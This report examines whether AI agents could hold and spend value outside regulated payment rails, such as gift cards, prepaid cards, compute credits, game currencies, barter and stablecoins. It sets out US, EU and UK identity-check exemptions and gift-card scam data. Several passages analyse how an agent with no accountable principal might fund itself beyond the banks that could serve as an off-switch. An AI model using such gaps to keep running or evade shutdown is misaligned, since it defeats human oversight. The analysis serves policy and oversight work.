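# Gift Cards, Prepaid Cards, Credits and Barter: Could AI Agents Run Outside Regulated Payments?

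## Which stores of value lie outside the regulated payment system?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, including buying and selling, with little human input. Running one means paying for computing power, the use of a language model and often other online services. Most of these payments travel over a regulated rail, a payment route whose operator (such as a bank, card issuer, money transmitter or crypto exchange) is legally required to identify customers and report suspicious activity. These operators can trace or refuse payments.

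Denton (2025), writing in a personal capacity on the Bank of England's staff blog, pointed out in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that an agent with money could hire people for jobs it cannot do itself, or buy computing power and copy itself onto it. But money moves through a fairly small number of institutions that can see and block transactions, so cutting an agent off from banks and card networks might work as an off-switch where no physical one exists.

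Denton considers crypto as one way around this, but argues that converting it to or from ordinary money still means going through a chokepoint such as an exchange. Denton does not discuss gift cards, prepaid balances, cloud credits, game money or swaps of services. All of them carry value, and often nobody checks who holds it. How large a gap that leaves depends first on what each instrument is and how closely it is tied to the banks.

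Developers want agents to be able to pay. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) quotes the view that agents' inability to hold and spend money is a "huge limiting factor". It also lists products from established payment firms that let agents buy things for consumers over the existing networks.

### What happens in an ordinary card purchase

*Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) gives the clearest public account of the card system, based on a meeting between Mastercard and Federal Reserve analysts. Its figures are old, but the structure it describes is still a good guide. A shop sends the customer's card details to its own bank, the acquirer, which passes them through the card network to the bank that issued the card. Automated tests then check whether the card is valid and whether the account is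 open, in good standing and has enough money or credit. Fraud controls run at several points along the route. The shop gets an answer within seconds, and both the shop and the issuing bank keep a record.

This first stage is authorisation. The banks then exchange the details of the purchase (clearing) and move the money between them (settlement). The U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works* describes the same sequence for card payments to federal agencies, with the money available the next day. The issuing bank also records refused payments and can use those records to detect fraud.

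Mastercard does not issue cards or contract with shops. According to Herbst-Murphy, Mastercard and Visa accepted only banks and other chartered financial institutions as clients in the United States, so every dollar between cardholder and shop settled among supervised firms. An authority that wants to stop a payment can do so at several points.

Identification happens when a customer opens an account, before any purchase. It is part of customer due diligence, the legal duty to identify a customer and understand the customer's activity. The identity step is known as KYC, or "know your customer". In the United States, banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers must all run customer identification programmes. Money transmitters have a narrower duty to verify identity for certain activity. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026),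 a proposal from the Treasury's financial crime bureau and four banking regulators, sets out these duties and would extend comparable ones to stablecoin issuers. The issuer would have to collect a name, a date of birth, a physical address and an identification number. A company can also be a customer, with a date of formation instead of a date of birth and documents such as articles of incorporation.

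Software has none of these, so an agent cannot open such an account in its own name. A person or company has to open it and let the agent spend from it.

### Five families

US regulators use the term "prepaid access" for funds that someone pays in advance and can use later through a card, code or account. Gift cards and prepaid cards both fit this definition, but they differ more than their similar appearance suggests.

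A closed-loop gift card works only with one seller or a defined group of sellers. FinCEN's *Definitions and Other Regulations Relating to Prepaid Access* (2011), still the basic U.S. rule on the subject, describes it as the successor to the paper gift certificate and as generally not redeemable for cash. Americans made 2.7 billion transactions with such cards in 2009. Retailers told FinCEN that the limits on spending and redemption made the cards awkward for criminals to use. Police and prosecutors complained that people could easily obtain prepaid products, move money through them quickly and use some of them, especially closed-loop ones, anonymously. Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different properties of the card.

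An open-loop prepaid card works wherever sellers accept its card network. Purchases go through the same authorisation, clearing and settlement as any other card purchase, and a bank usually backs the card, so it stays within the regulated payment system. The holder may be unnamed, because some low-value cards are exempt from identification requirements (the next section gives the legal thresholds). Even so, banks keep their existing anti-money-laundering duties for the prepaid programmes they take part in, as FinCEN noted in the question-and-answer guidance that accompanied its *Final Rule* (2011).

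Platform credits are balances with an online shop or service, and holders do not always buy them. In 2026, Blackhawk, a large gift card company, launched a system that shows shoppers their gift card money, refunds, promotional funds, loyalty rewards and goodwill payments in one place, according to Digital Transactions' *Blackhawk Debuts a Consolidated Stored Value Platform for Brands* (2026). Compute credits, the platform credits that matter most to an agent, are prepaid or granted balances that the holder can spend only on cloud computing or the use of AI models. Software usually spends them through an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge.

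Players buy game currencies or earn them in play, and spend them on items such as costumes and weapons, which they may also transfer to other players. In its 2011 guidance, FinCEN grouped games and software with songs and phone minutes, and said many such products would probably count as closed-loop prepaid access. FinCEN wrote that long before anyone sold credits for language models. A compute balance looks similar, but that is an inference from its design, not a ruling.

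Barter, the exchange of goods or services without money, differs from gift cards, prepaid cards and credits because it has no issuer and no balance. The only thing either side can store is the other's promise. For example, an agent might repair someone's code in return for time on that person's server.

| Family | Who issues it? | Does anyone identify the holder? | What does it buy? | Can the holder transfer it? | Can the issuer cancel it? |
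|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop gift card | A shop, chain or group of shops | Usually not; the number and PIN are enough | Goods and services from those sellers | Yes, by passing on the card or code | Yes |
| Open-loop prepaid card | Usually a bank, under a card network's brand | Depends on the card's limits and features | Almost anything from sellers on the network | The card can change hands; some programmes also allow transfers between users | Yes |
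| Platform and compute credits | An online platform, cloud provider or AI company | The provider has an account record, which may or may not show a verified identity | The provider's own services | Providers often forbid it, but anyone with the API key can spend the balance | Yes |
| Game currencies and items | A game publisher or platform | The publisher has a player account, often under a chosen name | Items and play inside the game | Varies by game | Yes |
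| Barter | Nobody | Only the other party, if it cares to | Whatever the other party offers | Rarely; a promise of service is hard to pass on | No issuer exists, but the other party can fail to deliver |

In four of the five families, a company keeps the ledger and can switch the value off. Except with open-loop cards, that company often has no legal duty to find out whose value it is. An agent that moves from a bank account to gift cards or credits can therefore still be cut off, but often by a company that, unlike a bank, can choose whether to identify the owner.

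### One $100 gift card

Suppose a shopper buys a $100 gift card for a clothing chain at a supermarket and pays with a debit card. The supermarket's bank, the card network and the shopper's bank all handle a record of the payment, and the shopper's bank has had the shopper's identity on file since the account opened. That bank ordinarily sees the amount and the shop, but not the gift card's number.

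Stripe, a payments company, explains in its guide *Gift card processing solutions* that the system links a unique number, typically with a PIN, to a value record and activates it at the point of sale, which is when the card gains its value. From then on, the $100 is held as an entry in a database that the chain's processor or platform maintains, not on the card itself. Every purchase, reload or balance check reads or changes that entry.

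The shopper gives the card to a friend or sells it. Resale between holders, usually below face value, is an established trade known as the secondary market. FinCEN's *Application of the Prepaid Access Rule to Closed Loop Prepaid Access* (2013) responds to a company whose business was exchanging consumers' gift cards. After a private handover, the database still shows $100, and the chain may never learn that the card has a new holder.

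The friend then spends $60 at the chain. The chain's system checks the card number and deducts the amount, leaving $40. The chain now knows when and where the friend shopped and what they bought. An online order would add an email address and perhaps a delivery address. No bank has to approve the purchase. If the chain suspects fraud, it can act on its own. For example, Cybersource, a payment processor, offers retailers gift card services that include voiding an activation, a reload or a redemption.

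The records of the purchase are split between companies. The bank can link a named person to a payment at a supermarket, and the clothing chain can link a gift card number to a pair of shoes. The supermarket probably has the record that connects the two, since it took the payment and activated the card, but someone has to request it. If the buyer had paid for the card in cash, the bank would have no record of the purchase.

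Still, the $100 in this example began in a bank account. Value held outside the regulated payment system was in many cases inside it one step earlier, and a person or firm had to pay for any gift card an agent receives, with cash or from an account.

### Stablecoins as a borderline case

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins in circulation reached $316 billion in October 2025, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Under those standards, exchanges and other firms that swap, transfer or hold stablecoins for customers must identify those customers. But a holder can also keep tokens in an unhosted wallet, whose keys only the holder controls, and send them directly to another such wallet without involving any firm that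 has anti-money-laundering duties. The standards generally place duties on intermediaries, not individuals.

The US proposal of June 2026 makes the same distinction. Someone who buys tokens from the issuer or redeems them with it directly can become its customer, but someone who sends tokens from a private wallet to a shop does not. The sender's only contact with the issuer is through a smart contract, the program on the blockchain that records the transfer. FinCEN and the other agencies argue that a smart contract does not collect identities, and that a duty to identify every holder worldwide "could potentially cripple the industry".

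Issuers keep considerable control over tokens after selling them. Many can block an address or freeze the tokens in it, and they can watch every transfer on a public blockchain. Under a companion US proposal, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) summarises it, customer due diligence and suspicious activity reports would apply only to an issuer's direct dealings, but the duty to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions would also cover transfers among other holders. These requirements are not settled. The governing statute, the GENIUS Act, takes effect on 18 January 2027, and *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the main regulator of national banks left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking when it finished its own rule in October 2026. Some tokens also lack a freeze function, and FATF suggests that freezes in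 2025 may push sanctioned Iranian groups towards one of them.

A stablecoin passes between strangers more easily than a gift card and can be spent with any seller who accepts it, but it leaves a public trail. Denton's answer about exchanges works only while the holder needs to turn the token into money that any seller accepts. FATF found cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods directly with stablecoins, but it found little data on how common such spending is, so the strength of Denton's answer remains uncertain.

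### Agents with and without an accountable principal

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent can spend with a high degree of independence and still have a principal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and makes transactions itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks. A purchasing agent at a large company could meet all four conditions while spending the company's money.

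For that sort of agent, unidentified stores of value are mostly irrelevant. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that company agents may not need their own money, only permission to spend within limits on identity, purpose and counterparty. Such agents can still make mistakes. Denton recounts how a journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first, but there was a known user to complain and to answer for the purchase.

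An agent with no human sponsor is a harder case. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of independence. At the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and payment routes, and can stop the agent by revoking its credentials. One level up, the agent controls its own funds, and its expected revenue at least covers its spending on model use, tools, computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. It could then keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared.

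However, Qu and colleagues stress that a self-funding agent at this level still depends on a particular host or an account that requires identification, and whoever controls the host or account can shut the agent down even if it has money left. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the same point about crypto wallets, which automate payment but don't stop the people who run the servers from turning them off. Whether an agent could depend on gift cards or credits for long is a separate question that requires evidence about its earnings and costs.

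Many agents will fall between these cases, with a principal whom no firm has identified. A shop that accepts a gift card code has little way of telling such an agent from one with an identified principal or one with no principal.

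## Where does the law draw the line?

Whether anyone must identify the holder of a prepaid balance depends mostly on how much the card or account can carry and what the holder can do with it. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all exempt small, restricted products from identity checks, but they define "small" and "restricted" quite differently.

### The US rule of 2011

Congress called for the US rule in a 2009 law on credit cards. FinCEN issued the rule in July 2011, when its director said that twelve years of new prepaid products had left gaps in the older regulations. The rule applies to any "prepaid program", an arrangement in which one or more firms provide prepaid access. The firm in charge of a covered programme must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme, report suspicious activity and keep records of customers and transactions. According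 to Digital Transactions' *New Rule To Fight Prepaid Money Laundering Mostly Exempts Closed-Loop Cards*, a trade press report from the time, the firm must keep customers' identifying details for five years after the card's last use. FinCEN expected the rule to cover about 700 providers.

The exemptions matter more here than the duties, and closed-loop products have the easiest terms. A closed-loop arrangement stays outside the rule as long as it limits the value associated with each device to $2,000 on any day, whatever its other features. A device can be a card, a code, a serial number or a PIN. FinCEN confirmed that a closed-loop card can work abroad and stay exempt, and gave the example of phone cards, which people often buy to call from other countries.

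Open-loop cards get a limit of $1,000, and they lose the exemption if they have any one of three features:

- the holder can use the card internationally
- users can transfer value to one another within the arrangement
- the holder can reload the card from a "non-depository source", meaning through anyone other than a bank or similar institution.

FinCEN reasoned that each of these could obscure where money comes from or goes. Under the reloading condition, a transfer from a bank account or a cash deposit at a bank counts as a depository reload, but topping up the card in a shop does not, whether the customer pays by cash, cheque or credit card. The rule therefore covers a card that people can refill at a pharmacy till, even if it never holds more than $50.

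Payroll cards are exempt if they meet the same three conditions. Cards that carry only government payments or certain health and dependent-care funds are exempt without having to meet those conditions.

A lot depends on whether a product counts as closed loop. The regulation requires a "defined merchant or location (or set of locations)", which FinCEN does not limit to a single chain. *Frequently Asked Questions regarding Prepaid Access* (FinCEN, 2016) says unaffiliated businesses can share a closed-loop product if they have joined up for that limited purpose and buyers can find out who the members are. A list of members on a public website is enough. FinCEN's example is an entertainment company that sells a card covering theme park tickets, hotel, meals and travel for a family weekend. FinCEN set no maximum number of merchants. A closed-loop card also keeps its status if state law requires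 the shop to refund a small leftover balance in cash.

### How a $1,100 balance can break a $2,000 limit

The daily limit does not cap the card's balance, as an example from FinCEN shows. A reloadable closed-loop card starts the day with $1,500 on it. The holder spends $1,000, leaving $500, and later adds $600. The card now holds $1,100 and has never held more than $1,500.

The card is still over the limit. FinCEN adds the $600 to the $1,500 that was already there, for a total of $2,100 for the day, and does not subtract spending. If the holder had added only $500, the total would have been exactly $2,000 and the card would have stayed within the exemption.

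The issuer bears the consequences, not the shopper. The arrangement loses its exemption if it *permits* reloads of that size, whether in one transaction or several, so an issuer that wants to stay exempt has to build the daily cap into its system. A card with a large balance limit and unrestricted reloads would bring its issuer under the rule even if most customers loaded $20 at a time.

The cap also applies per device rather than per person. FinCEN has said that nobody has to add up the separate closed-loop cards that one person buys in a day. Although one card cannot hold much, the issuer's exemption doesn't limit how many cards a person may have. This is probably the exemption's most important feature for anyone asking whether a large sum could be held under it.

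### The $10,000 limit at the till

A retailer becomes a "seller of prepaid access", with its own duties to report suspicious activity, keep records and run an anti-money-laundering programme, if it does either of two things. The first is selling cards from a covered programme that work before anyone has verified the customer's identity. The second is selling more than $10,000 of prepaid access of any kind, including closed-loop cards, to one person in one day without having policies "reasonably adapted" to prevent such sales.

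Under the second test, a retailer that sells someone $12,000 of gift cards does not automatically become a seller in the legal sense, because FinCEN accepts that reasonable policies sometimes fail. As a precaution, some shops began asking for identification at every sale, including social security and driver's licence numbers. FinCEN responded in 2016 that it "did not intend to institute such a sweeping requirement". It expected retailers to write an internal policy, explain it to the relevant staff and monitor sales in a way that suited their size. Retailers could extend an existing policy against large cash transactions to cover prepaid cards.

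A shop has to watch for unusually large purchases, but it can usually do so without learning customers' names. That works better at a till, where a cashier can recognize a returning customer, than online, where one buyer can order under several email addresses. Sales to other businesses for resale do not count, even above $10,000, because FinCEN wrote the definition to cover sales to the final customer.

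### Resale leaves the status unchanged

In 2012 a gift card exchange company asked FinCEN whether its business might end the exemption for the shops whose cards it handled. The company sometimes gave people another shop's card for theirs instead of money. One could argue that a shoe shop's card is no longer closed-loop if a customer can exchange it for cash or an electronics chain's card.

FinCEN rejected that argument in its 2013 ruling. It wrote that resale "cannot and does not alter the intrinsic status" of a card, so a card that began as exempt stays exempt. A resale also does not count as a transfer between users within the programme. FinCEN reasoned that people turn to a secondary market because the programme gives them no way to move a balance to someone else.

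This makes sense for the shop, which can't control what customers do with their cards afterwards. The law thus classifies a card by what its issuer allows, while the card's usefulness depends partly on what strangers will pay for it. A card that resells easily is closer to money than one that doesn't, but both have the same legal status. The ruling also has limits. The company had told FinCEN that it never exchanged closed-loop cards for general-purpose ones, and FinCEN reserved the right to decide differently on other facts. The company had asked only about the status of the cards, not about any duties the exchange business itself might have.

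### Compute credits under the same tests

In its 2011 answer, FinCEN treated songs, games and software as probable closed-loop products and put them outside the rule unless they allowed value or loads above $2,000. The same answer covered prepaid megabytes, the most useful comparison for compute credits. Like time on a rented processor or text from a language model, megabytes are a metered digital service that customers use up.

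Neither the 2011 nor the 2016 questions and answers cover cloud or AI credits, so the analysis below applies the general tests.

The legal definition starts with funds "paid in advance". Credits that a customer buys before using a service fit this easily. A free allowance for new customers fits poorly, because nobody has paid anything. An account billed at the end of the month for past use is not prepaid.

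The definition also requires a device or vehicle through which the holder reaches the funds. Its examples include codes and identification numbers, which an API key closely resembles. But the $2,000 limit applies per device, and a customer can often create several keys for one account. If each key is a device, it is unclear how to divide the shared balance among them. If the account is the device, a company that lets customers prepay $5,000 in a day would appear to be outside the exemption and might have to register and identify those customers. The second reading seems more natural, since the account holds the value and the key only gives access to it, but FinCEN's answers do not settle which is correct.

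Credits from a single provider clearly meet the "defined merchant" test. It is less certain that credits meet it when a cloud marketplace lets customers spend one balance on other companies' software. The 2016 answer on unaffiliated partners supports the marketplace's case, provided that customers can see which sellers take part and the sellers have joined for that limited purpose.

A small prepaid balance with an AI company is probably exempt in the United States, but a large one may not be. Many providers have their customers' billing details anyway, but having a card number on file does not mean a provider is legally required to verify who the customer is.

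### Game currencies, and when they become money transmission

A game currency that players buy with dollars and can spend only inside one game passes the same tests as a prepaid song. It becomes a different kind of product if holders can turn it back into money.

FinCEN addressed that situation in its March 2013 guidance on virtual currencies. The guidance covers "convertible" virtual currency, which has an equivalent value in real money or substitutes for it. A person who obtains such a currency and spends it on goods or services is a *user* and has no duties as a money services business. An *administrator* issues the currency and can withdraw it from circulation, and an *exchanger* trades it for money or other currencies as a business. Administrators and exchangers are generally money transmitters if they accept and pass on convertible currency, or buy and sell it. The guidance also limits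 the term "prepaid access" to real currencies, so a publisher whose coins are convertible cannot rely on the gift card exemption.

Two cases are fairly clear. A publisher that sells coins, never buys them back and blocks transfers between players is running something close to a gift card scheme. A publisher that runs a market where players sell coins for dollars looks like a money transmitter.

Many games fall in between, because the publisher bans cash sales in its terms of service but players trade for cash on outside websites anyway. An outside site that buys and sells the currency as a business looks like an exchanger. The publisher's position is harder to judge, and neither the gift card ruling of November 2013 nor the virtual currency guidance settles it. By analogy with the ruling, trade that the publisher does not run should not change the status of its product. But the ruling concerned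 cards denominated in dollars, and the guidance depends on whether a currency has an equivalent value in real money, which a busy black market arguably gives it.

Barter is outside all of these categories, though tax law still applies to it.

### The EU's €150 exemption

European payment law determines which firms need a licence to issue a card or handle a payment, while anti-money-laundering law determines which firms must identify their customers. The US rule largely treats these as one question. In Europe, a product can be exempt from identity checks even though its issuer needs a licence.

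The rule on identity checks is paragraph 7 of the EU's *Article 19 Application of customer due diligence measures* (2024), part of Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027. It concerns e-money, the EU term for prepaid electronic value that sellers other than the issuer accept. Supervisors may excuse issuers from identifying customers, in full or in part, where a product has a proven low risk and meets four conditions:

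- The holder cannot reload it, and it stores no more than €150.
- It buys only goods or services from the issuer or within a network of service providers.
- It has no link to a payment account, and the holder cannot exchange the stored value for cash or crypto.
- The issuer monitors transactions well enough to detect unusual or suspicious ones.

An American issuer that stays under $2,000 is exempt automatically, but a European issuer needs its supervisor's agreement, which the supervisor can refuse because the article says only that it "may" grant the exemption. The European exemption also bans reloading, so it can't cover the kind of card in FinCEN's example. Regardless of any exemption or threshold, the article requires firms to carry out customer due diligence whenever they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing.

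The article does not make clear how wide a "network of service providers" can be. A card for a few dozen shops seems to qualify. A prepaid card that works wherever a card network is accepted would require a very broad reading of the phrase, and a supervisor could reasonably decide that it does not qualify.

The regulation is much stricter about crypto. Under the same article, exchanges and other crypto firms must identify a customer even for a one-off transaction below €1,000, and must carry out further checks above that amount. From 2027, someone in the EU could buy a €100 voucher without giving a name, but not €100 of stablecoins from an exchange. The third condition, that an exempt voucher must not be exchangeable for crypto, is meant to keep vouchers and crypto separate. However, it governs what the voucher itself permits, and the article does not specify how it applies to a private sale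 of the voucher between two people.

The UK's rule comes from the same EU legislation. Regulation 38 of the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, as amended in 2019, lets issuers skip customer due diligence on e-money products that store no more than €150. The product must also either be non-reloadable, or work only in the UK and limit monthly payments to €150.

### Cards that are not e-money at all

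A department store's own gift card does not need the €150 exemption, because EU law has a separate "limited network exclusion" for instruments that work only in restricted ways. Value covered by this exclusion falls outside the e-money regime. The €150 limit is far lower than the US limit for cards accepted at many unrelated shops, but it does not apply to cards that work in one chain.

Much therefore depends on how large a network can grow before it stops being limited. National authorities have answered that differently, even though the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on the limited network exclusion under PSD2* (2022) set out how to assess networks and ranges of goods under the current payment services directive. Some firms with large payment volumes and a wide range of products still claimed the exclusion.

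A new Payment Services Regulation would tighten the exemption for limited networks. The agreed text is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to its introductory recitals, the same instrument should not work in more than one limited network or buy an unlimited range of goods. Authorities should consider how many places accept the instrument and where they are. Cards for a chain of stores, a shopping centre, fuel, parking or public transport can still qualify, but cards that work at a list of participating merchants should not, because such lists tend to grow.

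That last point is nearly the opposite of FinCEN's position in 2016, when a published list of partner merchants helped a product count as closed loop. A multi-brand gift card could be exempt in the United States but need a licensed issuer in the EU.

The Council of the EU also closed a smaller gap. The current directive defines a payment instrument partly as a "personalised" device, and someone could argue that a prepaid card with no name printed on it isn't personalised. The new text uses "individualised" instead, so that it covers nameless cards while still allowing them.

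The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to the voting records Berryman examined in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date for the final vote. Signature and publication would follow. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. The earliest realistic date for that is autumn 2028, and until then the current directive and the 2022 guidelines stand.

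For compute credits, European law is clearer than American law, at least for a single provider. A balance that only its issuer accepts is not e-money, and a credit that buys services only on the issuer's own website resembles the instruments that the new recitals leave out. Both points hold whatever the size of the balance. A platform that sells access to many companies' models from one balance would have to show that it is itself the seller. Otherwise it might resemble the ever-growing lists of merchants. This is again an inference from the general rules, because neither Article 19 nor the recitals on limited networks mention computing.

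| Product | Value limit | Can the holder reload it? | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US closed-loop card or code | $2,000 per device per day | Yes, within the daily limit | Works only with a defined merchant or group |
| US open-loop card | $1,000 on any day | Only through a bank or similar institution | No use abroad and no transfers between users |
| EU e-money, from July 2027 | €150 | No | Supervisor's consent, no exchange for cash or crypto, monitoring by the issuer |
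| UK e-money | €150 | Only if payments stay within €150 a month and inside the UK | Buys only goods and services |
| EU limited network card | No fixed value limit in the new recitals | No general ban in the new recitals | Small, defined network or the issuer's own premises |

### The argument over the exemptions

FinCEN received 76 comment letters on its draft. Many asked it to exempt closed-loop cards entirely, arguing that such cards are awkward for criminals to use. Digital Transactions reported that furniture shops and other sellers of expensive goods, which often put refunds on store cards, worried that they might have to go back to refunding in cash.

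Law enforcement officials were less convinced. They worried about cards that had high values, worked internationally, or could buy electronics, which are easy to resell. FinCEN agreed with industry that low-value closed-loop cards posed limited risks and set the threshold at $2,000, a compromise that it said helped with both sides' concerns. Nothing in Digital Transactions' account of the debate suggests that anyone had measured how misuse changed above or below that amount. The threshold also disadvantaged some legitimate products, such as employers' incentive cards, which an analyst at the consultancy Mercator said could carry up to $5,000.

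In Europe the argument was more about privacy. According to Frantz (2024), in *How does the new EU anti-money laundering regulation affect e-money products*, the European Commission first proposed extensive data collection even for products with a proven low risk. Associations of card companies campaigned against it, and the €150 exemption survived. Frantz, a legal director at epay, which sells such vouchers, argues that people without bank accounts depend on them and that identity checks would make many of them impossible to distribute. On the payment rules, EuroCommerce (2025), speaking for a coalition of issuers, distributors and retailers, asked legislators to confirm that shops which merely sell or redeem vouchers are not providing payment services. It warned that small businesses would otherwise face disproportionate costs.

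These companies have an obvious interest, but the privacy point doesn't depend on their claims. The American shops that demanded social security numbers for gift cards show that a rule aimed at $10,000 purchases can affect someone buying a birthday present.

The low-risk argument is weaker in one respect than it was in 2011. It assumes that the holder wants cash and will find restricted value inconvenient. Resale markets already reduce that inconvenience, and an AI agent may not need cash. If the agent's main expense is computing, credits that buy only computing would restrict it much less than they would a drug dealer.

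### No mention of AI agents

FinCEN's 2011 and 2016 answers don't mention AI agents. Neither do Article 19 of the EU regulation or the new payment text's provisions on limited networks and anonymous cards. These rules cover agents only through wording written for people and companies.

The American $10,000 test counts sales to a "person", which FinCEN's regulations define as an individual, a company or another entity with legal personality, so software doesn't qualify. If an agent buys gift cards for its principal, the natural reading is that the principal is the buyer, and purchases by several agents for the same principal should count together. The shop would need a way to know that the agents share a principal. If an agent has no principal, it is unclear whose purchases the shop should count.

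An article in EU law comes closer. It requires banks, e-money issuers and other regulated firms to carry out due diligence when they doubt whether the person they are dealing with is the customer or someone authorised to act for the customer. An issuer that noticed software spending from an account could well have such a doubt. But a clothing shop is not one of those firms, and a supervisor may already have excused the issuer from identifying anyone who holds a €150 voucher. The same article expressly overrides every exemption only when there is suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing. An agent that spends honestly earned vouchers on server time gives no grounds for that suspicion, even if nobody knows who, if anyone, is running it.

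## How do gift cards and prepaid cards carry scam proceeds?

Scam callers now routinely use closed-loop gift cards to collect money from victims. When FinCEN wrote its 2011 rule, retailers argued that these cards were too restricted to be much use to criminals. Court cases over the scams provide evidence of how much value can move through cards with no name attached, and how much labour it takes to move it.

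### Why callers ask for card numbers

A scammer calls, pretending to be a tax official, a technician, a well-known company or a relative in trouble, says money is due at once, and tells the victim to buy gift cards and read out the numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects reports of such scams. In an analysis of those reports, the FTC (2018) said con artists favour the cards because they can get cash quickly, the payment is largely irreversible, and they can remain anonymous.

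The cards are also easy for victims to buy. Chains such as Walmart, Target, Walgreens and CVS sell them. AARP's *Read This Before Buying Another Gift Card*, a guide from the American advocacy group for people over 50, points out that most people know how to use a gift card, unlike crypto. The bank's genuine customer makes the purchase in a shop, so automated checks may find little wrong with it.

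A card's number and PIN are usually enough to spend its balance, so a victim can pay a stranger on another continent by reading them out over the phone, and no bank or money transmitter handles that step.

The issuer can still freeze the card. In *Federal grand jury indicts 4 SoCal defendants*, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement tells victims to call the issuer immediately and ask for a freeze. But a freeze protects only what is left on the card, and victims have no reason to ask for one while they still believe the caller. In the same case, the US Department of Justice reports in *Los Angeles Trio Sentenced for Laundering Gift Cards* that the launderers' helpers spent Target's cards so quickly that the company could not recover the value for the victims.

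Callers also prefer certain brands. In 2018, 42% of people who said they paid a scammer with a gift card or reload card (which adds money to a prepaid card) used iTunes or Google Play. More recently, AARP listed Apple, Target, eBay, Walmart and Amazon. These brands all sell things that many people want, which probably makes their cards easier to use or resell than a restaurant's.

### Two crimes with the same card

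People often use "gift card fraud" for two different crimes. In the first, a caller persuades someone to buy a valid card and give away the code. About four in five gift and reload card payments reported to the FTC in 2018 involved an impostor.

The second crime is card tampering, or "card draining". Thieves tamper with unsold cards in a shop and return them to the rack, then take the balance after a customer has loaded money. The thieves don't have to talk the customer into anything, and the loss may go unnoticed until someone tries to use the card. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, cited an AARP survey in which almost a quarter of Americans had given or received a card with no balance, presumably because someone had stolen the money. More than half of the victims surveyed could not get a credit or refund. ProPublica also found a sheriff's report in which a Target loss-prevention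 officer put thefts from Target's customers at $300 million.

A telephone scammer can operate entirely from abroad, but tampering requires people to visit shops and handle cards. The FTC's payment-method figures are probably a better guide to telephone scams than to tampering, because someone who reads a card number to a caller can name a gift card as the payment method in a fraud report. Someone who buys a drained card has paid a real shop, perhaps with a debit card, and may not describe the loss in the same way.

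### What victims have reported

The FTC publishes reported losses on gift and reload cards as one category. Its 2018 analysis covers the early years, and its *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) gives the 2024 figure, based on 41,120 reports. Axios' *Retailers can't keep scammers away from their favorite payment form* (2024) gives the FTC's estimate for 2023, and AARP gives the FTC's estimate for 2025, based on more than 35,000 reports.

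| Period | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $20 million |
| 2016 | $27 million |
| 2017 | $40 million |
| January to September 2018 | $53 million |
| January to September 2021 | $148 million |
| 2023 | At least $217 million |
| 2024 | $212 million |
| 2025 | At least $233 million |

Reported losses nearly tripled between the first nine months of 2018 and the same months of 2021, then grew much more slowly. Small year-to-year changes mean little, because the FTC keeps adding late reports and new organisations start sending it data.

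Total reported fraud losses grew faster than gift card losses. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (2026) covers an FTC official's March 2026 testimony to Congress. Total reported losses rose 27%, from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025, while reported gift card losses rose about 10% and made up about 1.5% of the 2025 total.

Most scam money with a known route moved by means other than gift cards and prepaid cards. In 2024, victims reported losing $2.09 billion through bank transfers and payments and $1.42 billion through crypto. Bank transfers and payments were the largest category, and banks have to identify their customers. Scammers can therefore steal large sums without an unregulated channel, although a bank at least has records of the account that received the money.

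Gift cards matter more by number of victims than by dollars. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), gift cards were the second most commonly reported payment method among people aged 60 and over in 2024, after credit cards. They were the most commonly reported method for government impersonation, tech support, romance and family impersonation scams.

### How underreporting affects the 1.5%

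The $233 million and the $15.9 billion are both too low because most victims never file a report. They may be too low by different factors, so the true share could be quite different from 1.5%.

The FTC's estimate of unreported losses relies on a study that compared customer records from nine of its enforcement cases with the complaints it had received about the same companies. In cases where the average loss was below $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% where it was above $1,000. No case had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study offers no direct evidence about the biggest losses, which make up most of the money reported lost.

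The FTC therefore calculated the 2024 total in two ways. The first applies the 6.7% rate to every loss of $1,000 or more:

- $154 million in reported losses under $1,000, divided by 0.02, gives about $7.7 billion.
- $12.6 billion in larger reported losses, divided by 0.067, gives about $188 billion.

Together these come to an estimated $195.9 billion. The second calculation assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report. That leaves $11.8 billion of reported losses unadjusted, and the total falls to $31.3 billion.

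Gift card losses tend to be fairly small, with a median of $500 in 2018, although some victims lose far more. If the 6.7% rate applied to all $212 million in gift card losses for 2024, the true figure would be about $3.2 billion, or 1.6% of the FTC's high estimate and about 10% of its low one. Applying the 2.0% rate to the smaller losses would raise both shares. These percentages are only illustrations, since the FTC has not published a separate estimate for gift cards, but they suggest that 1.5% is more likely too low than too high.

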